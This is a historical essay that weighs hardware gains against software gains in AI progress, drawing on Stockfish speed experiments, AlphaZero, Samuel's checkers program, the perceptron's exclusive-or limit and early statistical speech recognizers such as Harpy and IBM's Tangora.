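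The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. It gives hardware 600 points and software 800, splitting the extra 200 equally. In the earlier alpha-beta pruning example, where a faster machine added either four or eight of the nine plies gained, it gives hardware six plies, or two-thirds.

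The equal split is only a convention, though a reasonable one for assessing past progress. The average doesn't help someone decide what to fund next, because they start from a particular program and machine.

### Stockfish at the speed of a 1990s PC

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how a newer chess program plays at the speeds of older computers. Hippke used Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of a free program that has ranked at or near the top for more than a decade. He limited the number of positions it could search instead of running it on old computers, and simulated 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older programs. He used published benchmarks to estimate which processors would have reached each speed.

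When Stockfish was slowed to 68 million instructions a second, its rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level in 1997. A 100-megahertz Intel 486, which came out in 1994, runs about 70 million. On these figures, a desktop PC running the software of 2016 would have been as strong as Kasparov three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

In a follow-up, Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, published more of the working. He started from a rating of 3302 with 22.5 seconds a move on a 2.4-gigahertz processor, or about 17.5 million positions a move. He then matched Stockfish against a copy with half the compute, matched that copy against one with half as much again, and continued through twelve halvings. Single steps jump around (one cost 175 points and the next only 86), so this table groups them in fours:

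| Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

Doubling the speed adds about as much strength at the bottom of the range as an extra ply did for Belle, but adds little at the top. Where the gains shrink depends on the program. Hippke cites a similar experiment in which Houdini 3, from 2013, still gained 70 points or more per doubling up to about four million positions a move, while Stockfish 8's gains dropped below that at about one million.

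Hippke's second study moved the date of the hardware needed to match Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, because he used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings. His figures leave the date uncertain, however. Interpolating between them gives about 83,000 positions a move for Stockfish to reach a rating of 2850, or 3,700 positions a second at 22.5 seconds a move. He lists a 1989 PC with a 33-megahertz 386 processor at 1,000 positions a second and a 1995 Pentium at 6,200, which suggests a date before 1997. At three minutes a move, as in Kasparov's match, even the 386 would be fast enough.

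That is hard to believe, and the rating scale may be the problem. The baseline of 3302 comes from computers playing each other, and 2850 on their list may not mean the same as Kasparov's 2850. A mismatch of 200 points would change the required speed about fourfold. Hippke also kept memory constant. Stockfish's default table takes 128 megabytes, which he considered possible but uncommon for a PC of the 486 era. The exact year is therefore doubtful, but an ordinary PC of the mid-to-late 1990s would probably have been enough.

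### How newer programs save work

Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes. If the ratings are comparable, Stockfish 8 reached the same level by examining 83,000, over 400,000 times fewer. The difference would still be very large if the rating scales were badly mismatched.

Much of the progress from software comes from selective search. Besides the null-move method that Fritz used in 1995, modern programs use late move reductions. They order the moves from most to least promising, search the later ones less deeply, and search a move again at full depth if it turns out better than expected. This lowers the risk of overlooking a good move, which led Slate and Atkin to abandon selective search.

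A test on the TalkChess forum, *Some fun with Komodo 8*, shows how much these methods reduce the number of positions a program has to search. Komodo 8 and Shredder 6, a program from about 2002, each searched ten plies deep. Over 100 games they were nearly equal, with 37 wins for Komodo, 41 for Shredder and 22 draws. But Shredder examined an average of 2,334,303 positions per search, about 36 times as many as Komodo's 64,039. Shredder itself searched far fewer positions than earlier programs would have at the same depth, because each of its last five plies multiplied the number of positions by 2.86, compared with about six in Belle's time.

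These counts leave out the time each program spent on a position, so they aren't ratios of compute.

### Old programs on new machines

The opposite test was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke played Rebel 6, a strong commercial program from the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. By the Elo formula, a program that drew three of 1,000 games and lost the rest would be about 1,130 points weaker, so the gap was probably at least that large, but the result sets no upper limit. The programs also played without opening books, so many of the games may have been nearly identical.

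Hippke got more useful numbers by comparing two versions closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the search speed of a good processor costing less than $1,000 grew only about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. The factor of 32 is a compute-equivalent gain, the amount by which compute would have to grow to match an improvement in method. Software therefore contributed five doublings, and hardware contributed about three.

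Hippke also expressed the result in rating points. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead of Stockfish 3 on a public rating list and 631 ahead in the Stockfish team's tests, where the program plays earlier versions of itself. He divided 189 by these two figures and concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress.

Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain. Dividing by them therefore overstates hardware's share of the total. Adding the 189 points from hardware to each gap lowers that share to 33% on the public list and 23% in self-play. This calculation credits hardware before software. A Shapley value, which averages over both orders, would also need the points that Stockfish 13 gained from the same speedup, which Hippke did not report. He tested only games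 of 30 seconds or less, though he expected the result to hold in slower games.

Old programs may also be unable to use everything a new machine offers. Koch notes in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that an old optimisation program written for one processor core gets no automatic benefit from extra cores, and that a 32-bit program gets none from memory beyond four gigabytes. The same is true of chess programs, so running an old one on a new machine can make hardware progress look smaller than it was, because part of the machine goes unused.

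### Software that suits bigger computers

Some improvements in chess software are adaptations to faster computers, because programmers write for the machines they have. A search method that helps only after a million positions would have been useless to Bernstein in 1957. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment to separate such adaptations from improvements that would have helped on any machine.

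He proposed two matches:

1. The old program runs on its own old hardware. How little compute does the new program need to beat it?
2. The new program runs on its own new hardware. How much compute does the old program need to beat it?

The first match measures improvement at the task the old program was built for. It may understate what programmers could do, since few people now write for slow machines. The second also includes adaptation to faster hardware. Christiano gave a hypothetical case in which the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware to equal the old program, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to equal the new one.

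Hippke's data allow a rough estimate for the first match. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reached 2439 by searching about 17,000 positions a move. Judging by the speed of the 75-megahertz model, Stockfish could search 170,000 positions on that Pentium in 22.5 seconds, or 1.3 million in three minutes. It would therefore need between a tenth and an eightieth of the compute Rebel used, depending on how much time Rebel had per move in the games that produced its rating.

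In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, TalkChess member Zhukov ran a more extreme match of the second kind, between an April 2020 version of Stockfish and Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, on the same processor core. Stockfish had 8 seconds plus 0.04 seconds a move, and Fruit had 140 minutes plus 40 seconds a move, or about ten seconds against three hours in a 60-move game. Stockfish still crushed Fruit, according to *The future of computer chess*, a 2025 discussion in the same forum. At this level, fifteen years of software progress made more difference than a thousandfold increase in compute.

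By Hippke's benchmarks, a good home processor ran Stockfish about 11,500 times faster in 2021 than in 1995, doubling in speed every 1.9 years. For matching a strong program of the mid-1990s, this hardware gain is far larger than the software gain of 10 to 80 times. But an old program may not be able to match Stockfish in 2020 with any affordable amount of compute, because each doubling adds so little strength at high levels of play. The same history can therefore support opposite claims about whether hardware or software mattered more, depending on the level of play used for the comparison.

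### Grace's estimates for six fields

When nobody has tested old software on new hardware, or the reverse, researchers can estimate the effect of hardware and attribute the rest to software. Katja Grace did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that covered logic problems, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. In many of these areas, software gains were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, so software contributed a third to a half of the total gain.

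For chess, AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* summarises her result as about 50 Elo points a year, with roughly half coming from hardware, and describes the hardware estimates as very noisy. They would be noisy because hardware's share depends heavily on how many points a doubling in computer speed is worth. If speed doubles every two years and each doubling is worth 50 points, hardware supplies 25 points a year and software the other 25. If each doubling is worth 100 points, the rule of thumb from Belle's time, hardware supplies all 50. Hippke's table includes doublings worth more and less than these figures.

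Hardware plays a larger role in Robert Hyatt's estimates for Crafty. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, reports that in 2010 Hyatt attributed about 360 points to software and 800 to hardware, which makes the software share 31%. But Crafty was one programmer's project, and the best available programs could have improved faster.

Neil Thompson and colleagues attributed 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power, far more than the half that Grace attributed to it. Their statistical fit may overstate hardware's share by including some gains from software. Grace's method can err the other way, because any hardware effect she underestimated would count as software.

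Grace thought her estimates probably overstated software progress, because people keep records of problems on which programs are improving and cite the most impressive cases afterwards. In competitions for solving logic problems, she found gains of 5% to 15% a year, but surveys that chose their problems after the fact showed much faster progress. Her examples from physics simulation also came from people who wanted to illustrate what better software could do.

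### The swapped test on logic problems

Those logic problems provide a useful check outside games. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the program gets a formula of true-or-false variables and must find values that make the whole formula true, or prove that none exist. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so 50 variables give about 10^15. Engineers use SAT programs to look for faults in chip designs, among other things.

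In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared progress in hardware and algorithms by imagining two teams competing to solve the most problems. One team used modern SAT programs on 20-year-old computers, and the other used 20-year-old programs on modern computers. The researchers concluded that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware, but acknowledged that such a contest can easily compare unlike things.

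This is better evidence than Grace's remainder because it comes from testing both hardware and software, but the number of problems solved still depends on which problems are in the set. Problems that both teams solve easily, or that neither can solve, don't help to compare them.

In a talk on the history of SAT solving, Biere compared 25 competition winners from 1992 to 2023, along with other historically interesting programs, on the same hardware and concluded that the programs were still getting faster. The comparison was a response to some researchers' claim that the field had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. Because every program ran on the same machine, faster processors can't explain the improvement. The comparison doesn't include old hardware, so it doesn't measure the relative contributions of hardware and software.

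### Did fast machines write the better programs?

All of these tests measure the compute a program uses while it plays or solves a problem, but not the compute programmers used to develop it. Modern programmers test each change to a program by having it play huge numbers of games.

Small improvements are hard to detect. A program that is 2 Elo points stronger should score 50.3% against its predecessor. If half the games are draws, it takes about 60,000 games for that advantage to reach two standard errors. Hippke says most Stockfish testing uses very fast games of about 30 seconds each. At that rate, 60,000 games take one processor core three weeks. On a machine a thousand times slower, the same number of games with the same amount of search would take 57 years. Testing fifty such improvements, which would add up to 100 points, would require three million games.

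Members of the TalkChess discussion ended up arguing about this. Chris Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, accepted that there had been "some software progress" but maintained that hardware had enabled most of it. He argued that extra memory and speed allowed methods that had been physically impossible before. As an example, he asked whether using a larger memory to extend an endgame database from ten pieces to eleven would be progress in hardware or in software. Another member observed that someone could now emulate an old program a thousand times faster and improve it just by trying new weights in its evaluation function.

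A member called syzygy replied that Stockfish without its neural network would run well on a 2005 PC. He had two gigabytes of memory that year and thought 512 megabytes would be more than enough. He estimated that single-core speed grew less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020, which can't explain a program that wins with a thousandth of its opponent's time. He agreed that hardware had enabled the progress, through the internet and the ability to play many fast test games.

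Syzygy and Whittington disagree partly about what counts as the cause of progress in chess programs. Syzygy was right that Stockfish, once written, needs no new hardware to beat Fruit. A copy sent back to 2005 would have been the strongest program in the world by a wide margin. But Whittington had a good point about how programmers developed Stockfish. Programmers in 2005 would have struggled to produce it themselves because they couldn't have run enough test games.

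The economist Robin Hanson suggested that this dependence might be general. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he asked why Grace had found gains of similar size from improving hardware and improving algorithms, and considered whether hardware gains drive algorithm gains. If so, a slowdown in hardware would slow algorithms too, and governments would do better to subsidise hardware research, since the algorithms would follow a little later anyway. He invited other explanations. The chess evidence supports some dependence, but null-move search greatly reduced the computation Fritz needed on a 1995 PC, so better methods didn't always require faster machines.

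### Pocket Fritz and AlphaZero

In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It ran on an HTC phone and examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Its performance rating was 2898, slightly above Hsu's figure of about 2875 for Deep Blue.

The performance rating is less reliable than it looks. A score of 9½ out of 10 puts a player about 510 points above the opposition, so the opponents averaged a little under 2400, far below Kasparov. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered the rating by 130 points. Even so, a phone played at grandmaster strength with very little searching, which is hard to explain without better software.

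Hardware also contributed. The phone's processor ran at 528 megahertz, nearly six times the clock rate of the PC on which Fritz had beaten IBM's machine in 1995. Pocket Fritz used a version of Hiarcs, a chess program that already existed for PCs, so its developers could work on computers much faster than the phone.

AlphaZero is a harder case because the number of positions it examined doesn't show how much compute it used. In December 2017 its developer, DeepMind, announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It searched far more selectively because a neural network scored each position and indicated which moves to explore.

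AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions, but it did far more arithmetic on each one, so it used more than a thousandth of Stockfish's compute. It played on four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks, each with a peak rate of 92 trillion operations a second. At 80,000 positions a second, that allows up to 4.6 billion operations per position. Hsu had estimated that imitating Deep Blue's work on one position would take at most 40,000 instructions.

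AlphaZero used much more compute in training than in play. It started with only the rules and learned from 44 million games against itself, which DeepMind generated in nine hours on 5,000 TPUs. The four-TPU machine that played the match would have needed about 15 months to generate them. A test that counts only the compute used during play would treat the results of this training as better software.

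AlphaZero's match against Stockfish did not show that a neural network was necessary for that level of play. AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. By early 2020, Stockfish's developers rated version 11, which still had a conventional evaluation function, 150 points above the version that lost to AlphaZero. Stockfish 11 and AlphaZero never played each other, and the developers' figure may be inflated if it comes from self-play, but conventional programming had closed much of the gap, if not all of it.

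Stockfish then adopted a neural network too, a small one designed to run quickly on ordinary processors. For version 14, in 2021, Stockfish's developers trained the network on billions of positions scored by earlier versions of the program and billions more scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. Christiano had asked experimenters to leave out such knowledge if producing it took more compute than the old program's developers could have afforded. Leaving out two older kinds of stored knowledge makes little difference. Hippke estimates that the largest endgame databases, which take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 points and that opening books add less. But the network is part of Stockfish's evaluation function, and removing it would leave a different program. Stockfish 14 on a 1997 PC would therefore rely on training that nobody could have paid for in 1997.

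## Learning machines of the 1950s and 1960s

Stockfish's developers trained their network on billions of scored positions, but the first learning programs had far less data. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, tested a checkers program over 28 practice games, in which it corrected its evaluation function about 20 times per game. In the same decade Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort pictures into classes. Both men had too little computing power, but faster machines would have solved only some of their problems.

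### Samuel's memory tape

Samuel had a checkers program running on the IBM 701 in 1952, rewrote it for the IBM 704 in 1954 and finished the first version that learned in 1955. In his 1959 paper, he called the basic program quite similar to Strachey's draughts program, but by Samuel's timings the 704 carried out about 39,000 instructions a second, some forty times as many as the Ferranti. The program looked at least three plies ahead, followed captures further, and usually took about 30 seconds a move.

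His simplest learning method, rote learning, saved the positions that came up in play, along with their search scores. If a later three-ply search ended in a saved position, the stored score already took account of three further plies, so the program in effect looked six plies ahead. It saved that result too, and the next search to reach it in effect looked nine plies ahead. Finding a saved score took 2.3 milliseconds once the right part of the list was in memory, while recomputing it would have taken about a second.

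The program stored its list of positions on magnetic tape. To save space, it turned every position round so that Black was to move. It gave each position an age, which it increased at intervals and halved whenever the position proved useful. It deleted positions that grew too old.

Rote learning in Samuel's checkers program needed one fix unrelated to hardware. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so the program found a win after nearly every move and had no basis for choosing the moves that made progress. Samuel had it lower a position's score slightly for each ply of delay, so that it chose the quickest win.

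The tape eventually held just over 53,000 positions, or about 900,000 bytes. The program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice". He estimated that a significantly better middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions, which comes to about four million of the 704's memory words. He thought the method was practical on that machine up to roughly one million words.

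Memory was therefore a limit, and so was speed. At 30 seconds a move, collecting a million new positions would have taken about a year of continuous play, even if every move had produced one worth keeping.

### Learning by generalization

Samuel's other method needed little storage because it kept only the lessons of past games. The evaluation function added up 16 terms, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. The program picked these terms from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. A separate term for the number of pieces had a fixed weight.

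Samuel's program had no correct scores to learn from, so it used the results of its own search. It scored a position directly with the formula, then compared that score with the one its search produced one move later. If the later score was higher, the formula had undervalued the position, so the program increased the weight of terms that had counted in the position's favour and reduced the weight of terms that had counted against it.

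A formula could pass this test without measuring anything useful. Samuel gave the example of a formula that counted the squares on the board, since looking ahead would always confirm the count. The fixed term for pieces prevented this.

For practice, the program played both sides. One side, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha did badly three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

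Samuel's program made about 20 corrections per game, so it used computer time much better than Shannon's scheme for a self-improving chess program, which would have learned only who won each game. At 30 seconds a move, all 28 games would have taken about 16 hours.

The first 28 games were erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and amateurs who played the program partway through found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel blamed flaws in his learning rules, such as that they credited the program for its opponent's blunders and introduced new terms too often. He changed the rules and ran a new series on the same kind of machine. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the earlier series. Samuel warned that the figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from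 adopting Alpha's weights for some of the games. But the weights had become much more stable without any extra computing power.

Samuel reported that his checkers program could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. This was an easy standard to meet, since he later described himself as "not a very good checker player". After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending where rote learning would have helped.

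Samuel's checkers program would not have improved much with more practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that this kind of learning soon reached a plateau because his list of terms was inadequate. The program could adjust the weights of the terms on the list but could not invent terms he had left out.

### The 1967 program

By then Samuel had moved to an IBM 7094, which could do 15 million additions a minute, according to a contemporary account quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. That is about six times the 704's instruction rate. He was also using alpha-beta pruning, which shortened the search much more than the faster processor did. Forced captures kept the average number of moves to about six per position. Alpha-beta cut the effective number to about four, and his best method of ordering moves cut it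 to 2.6. At that number, a ten-ply search ends in about 14,000 positions instead of 60 million, a reduction of more than 4,000-fold. The faster processor let the program search one ply deeper without pruning and about two plies deeper with it.

Samuel also sped up learning by training the program on master games. He put about 250,000 positions from these games on tape and had the program compare its preferred move with the master's. Because the master's move supplied the answer, the program needed hardly any search and processed 300 to 600 moves a minute instead of about one. Samuel based one set of weights on roughly 150,000 positions, which would take four to eight hours at the new rate and more than three months at the old one.

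Samuel also replaced the sum of weighted terms with tables. A sum gives each feature a fixed value, so it cannot represent a feature that is good only in combination with another. A single table with an entry for every combination can, but for the 24 features in his latest design it would have needed about 6 trillion entries. Because memory was short, Samuel split the features among six small tables, whose outputs served as inputs to further tables. Together the tables took up about 10,000 words of memory.

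Samuel expected the tables to be much better than the sum. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admitted that they never were, and that even players below master strength had found ways to steer the program into positions it handled badly.

Samuel's own explanations involved both hardware and method. In the draft he called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that his procedure had merit, and predicted that better hardware would make obsolete much of the effort spent on saving time and memory. But he also blamed his assumptions, and regretted that the program had never had access to the reasoning of expert players. In 1967 he had listed five defects of the earlier program, including slow learning. The only one on which he reported no progress was the lack of a way to generate new terms.

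### The game against Robert Nealey

Popular accounts made Samuel's checkers program sound much stronger than it was. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a Connecticut player whom IBM described as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta history reproduces a correction by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook was much stronger than Samuel's. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and he had not played in any of the leading national events.

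The game was also poor evidence of mastery. According to Chinook's analysis, it was even until Nealey's 16th move, when he took his last guard off the back row and let the program get a king without giving anything up. The program later blundered too, with a move that Samuel praised in his notes as a masterstroke. That move should have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance.

Nealey won the postal rematch with one win and five draws. Samuel had an analyst pick the program's six worst moves from those games, then retried those moves with different numbers of terms. Using 20 terms instead of 15 fixed none of them, while using 10 improved two, so spending more computation on each position did not help.

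The program also failed to beat the world champion, Walter Hellman. Schaeffer says it lost all eight games it played in 1966 against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury. Samuel reports a slightly better result from 1965, when Hellman won four games by post and drew one that he played in a hurry across the board. Neither account supports the claim, which magazines were still printing in the late 1970s, that computers were unbeatable at checkers.

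### The perceptron's learning rule

Samuel had considered neural networks in 1959 but set them aside. He cited Rosenblatt's work among others, compared the networks people could build or simulate with the nervous systems of animals, and concluded that practical devices were a long way off, mainly because the networks were too small.

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and adds one further adjustable number, b. If the total is above zero, it outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. With two inputs the condition for a 1 is

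w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0.

The learning rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the output should have been 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b. If the output should have been 0, it subtracts them instead.

Suppose the weights are 1 and −2, b is 0, and both inputs are 1. The total is −1, so the perceptron outputs 0. If the right answer is 1, the weights become 2 and −1 and b becomes 1. The total for the same inputs is now 2, so the perceptron correctly outputs 1. The change may make the output for another example wrong, so the perceptron goes through the whole set of examples repeatedly.

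If some set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this simple rule is guaranteed to find one after a finite number of mistakes.

### From the IBM 704 to the Mark I

Rosenblatt first simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704, the same model that Samuel used. In a US Navy demonstration in July 1958, the simulation learned after about 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

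His group then built a special machine, the Mark I. It had 400 photocells in a 20 × 20 grid. Fixed and largely random wiring connected them to 512 association units, each of which responded to some combination of light and dark squares. The machine is usually described as having 512 adjustable weights. Each weight was a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a volume knob, which an electric motor turned during learning.

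An IBM 704 had to process the connections one at a time, while the circuits of a purpose-built machine operated simultaneously. Rosenblatt wrote in 1960 that the burden on an ordinary computer soon became excessive as the number of connections grew, and that some designs might have to be built before anyone could explore them fully. A 704 also cost about $2 million, while in 1958 the Navy expected the first purpose-built perceptron to cost $100,000.

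The Mark I was probably small enough for the 704 to simulate. If each photocell fed 40 association units, there would be 16,000 connections. At one instruction per connection, the 704 would need about 0.4 seconds per picture. Speed would have become a serious problem with the larger networks Rosenblatt had in mind.

### Exclusive-or

Some problems defeat a perceptron at any speed. Exclusive-or is the standard example: the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 if both are 0 or both are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made this kind of limit plain in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). For a single layer of adjustable weights, exclusive-or imposes four conditions:

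- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, subtracting b cannot make the total smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights can satisfy all four.

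The learning rule has no way to detect this. If it starts with every number at zero and takes the examples in the order above, it finishes its second pass with weights of 0 and −1 and b at 1. The third pass then goes like this:

| Inputs | Right answer | Total | Output | w₁, w₂ and b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, −1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, −1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
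| 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0, −1, 1 |

The perceptron gets all four examples wrong and ends the pass with the same numbers it started with. Every later pass is therefore identical, and even a computer a million times faster would only repeat the same errors more quickly.

A second layer solves the exclusive-or problem with almost no computation. One unit outputs 1 if either input is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above one half. The Ferranti Mark 1 could have done this in a few dozen instructions.

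The hard part was getting a machine to find such weights for itself. Rosenblatt's rule needs to know what a unit should have output, but the examples give the right answer only for the final unit, so they don't show which earlier units caused an error. Backpropagation, which later made it practical to train several layers, addresses this problem.

### Methods that are slow and methods that cannot succeed

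Samuel wrote that if the program could look far enough ahead, it would need to check only whether it was still in the game. He estimated that a complete search of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices and take 10^21 centuries at three billion choices a second. Such a search was far too slow but could give the right answer, so faster machines, larger memories and better pruning all brought success closer. In 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues used a much smaller search to prove that checkers is a draw with perfect play.

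A single layer of weights working directly on the two inputs cannot learn exclusive-or, even on faster hardware. Samuel's weighted sum had the same weakness when the value of one feature depended on another, but his program could partly make up for a bad formula by searching deeper, while the perceptron did no search.

Extra hardware can sometimes make an impossible problem solvable, but the amount needed may be enormous. The Mark I Perceptron's association units came before its adjustable weights, so it could have computed exclusive-or for two photocells if the random wiring happened to include suitable units. Minsky and Papert showed how quickly the number of units needed can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose the machine has to decide whether the number of lit squares is odd, and each association unit can check only whether every square in its own set is lit. It then needs a unit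 for every possible set of squares, which means about a million units for 20 squares and about 10^120 for the Mark I's 400.

A perceptron's errors do not show whether it needs more training or is unable to learn the task. If suitable weights exist, the perceptron's learning rule is guaranteed to make only a finite number of mistakes. But that number can be very large, and it depends on how cleanly the examples separate, which the operator usually doesn't know in advance. Someone whose perceptron was still making errors after a week could reasonably have asked for a faster computer. For exclusive-or, it took a proof to show that a faster computer would not help, because no suitable weights exist.

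## Speech recognition and neural networks, 1970s to 2012

A single-layer perceptron can't compute exclusive-or, however fast the computer, but two later learning methods were limited mainly by slow computers and too few examples. James Baker demonstrated a statistical speech recognizer in 1974. The first home-computer program of that type to take dictation at a normal speaking pace went on sale 23 years later, in 1997. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and in 2012 a much larger network of the same general design won the leading image recognition contest. Researchers also improved both methods during those years, so hardware doesn't explain the whole delay.

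### A statistical model of speech

According to *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), IBM worried in the early 1970s that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing need and that its business would dry up. Somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a lot of computing. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the new speech group in 1972.

IBM's recognizer first turned speech into labels, 100 per second, chosen from 200 types. The same word produces different labels each time someone says it, so the program needed a model of the variation. A hidden Markov model treats a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each part of a sound. At every step the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, and each state produces each label with a certain probability. The program has to infer the states from the labels.

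Suppose a word has two states, and at each step the speaker stays in the current state with probability 0.6 and moves on with probability 0.4. The first state produces label x 80% of the time, and the second produces label y 90% of the time. The program receives x, x, y. If the speaker changed state after the second label, the probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.138. If the change came after the first label, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.017, so the later change is eight times as likely.

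The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the recording, as in chess. But the program has to remember only the best path into each state at each step, so the work grows in proportion to the recording's length. Andrew Viterbi published this method in 1967.

Sound alone cannot distinguish "two" from "too", so the recognizer also needs a model of which words tend to follow each other. It looks for the word string W that maximises

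P(A | W) × P(W),

where A is the string of labels. Hidden Markov models supply the first factor. For the second, Jelinek's group used trigrams, which estimate the probability of each word from the two words before it. If "items for" occurs 20 times in a collection of text and "four" is the next word in five of those cases, its estimated probability is 25%.

### Harpy and the cost of a second of speech

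The US defence research agency ARPA funded a competing effort from 1971. Its goal was a system that understood connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, made fewer than 10% semantic errors and used about 300 million instructions per second of speech. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the programs his group at Carnegie Mellon University built to meet this goal.

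Baker's program, Dragon, used a hidden Markov model and examined every path. It got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69% for the group's earlier Hearsay-I, but it ran 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre completed in 1976, combined features of both. At each step it kept only the paths close to the best one, a method called beam search. On a task with 1,011 words, it had a word error rate of 3% and a semantic error rate of 5%, and it ran about ten times faster than the goal required.

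Harpy was ten times faster than the goal but still needed around 30 million instructions to process each second of speech. Its PDP-10 computer carried out roughly 400,000 instructions a second, so a second of speech would have taken more than a minute. A version that divided the work among several processors ran faster than real time on some tasks.

Harpy also needed a lot of memory. Reddy wrote that its way of storing knowledge did not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words, and his group was working on a version that kept most of its network on disk.

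Dragon's computing requirements give a rough estimate of how much of the 23-year wait was due to hardware. It used up to 50 million instructions per second of speech, and the 100-megahertz Intel 486 of 1994 ran about 70 million instructions a second. A desktop computer could therefore have run the 1974 program in real time after 20 years, but the program would still have got half the sentences wrong. The 1997 product also needed better models and more training data.

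### IBM's route to the Tangora

IBM's early recognizers processed speech on mainframes, well after the speaker had finished. The Next Platform's *From Mainframes to Deep Learning Clusters* reports the recollections of Michael Picheny, who joined IBM's speech group at about that time. Three minicomputers working in parallel were the first to reach real-time speed. Personal computers with added accelerator cards followed in the 1980s, and by the 1990s an ordinary processor could handle recognition on its own.

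Jelinek's group took its first test sentences from an artificial grammar with a perplexity of about seven, meaning that only about seven words were likely at each point. Around 1978 the group moved on to sentences from IBM's correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and promised management real-time performance by 1984. It kept the promise, but speakers had to pause after every word. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) gives the system's accuracy as better than 94% for words in its vocabulary.

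The personal-computer version was called the Tangora, after a champion typist. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues (1987), in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, compared a 5,000-word model with its successor:

| System | Vocabulary | Hardware | Word errors | Time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, 1976 | 1,011, connected speech | PDP-10 | 3% | Over a minute |
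| IBM, about 1984 | 5,000, with pauses | Computers with array processors | Under 6% | Real time |
| Tangora-5, 1986 | 5,000, with pauses | PC-AT, two signal-processor units | 2.9% | 0.84 seconds |
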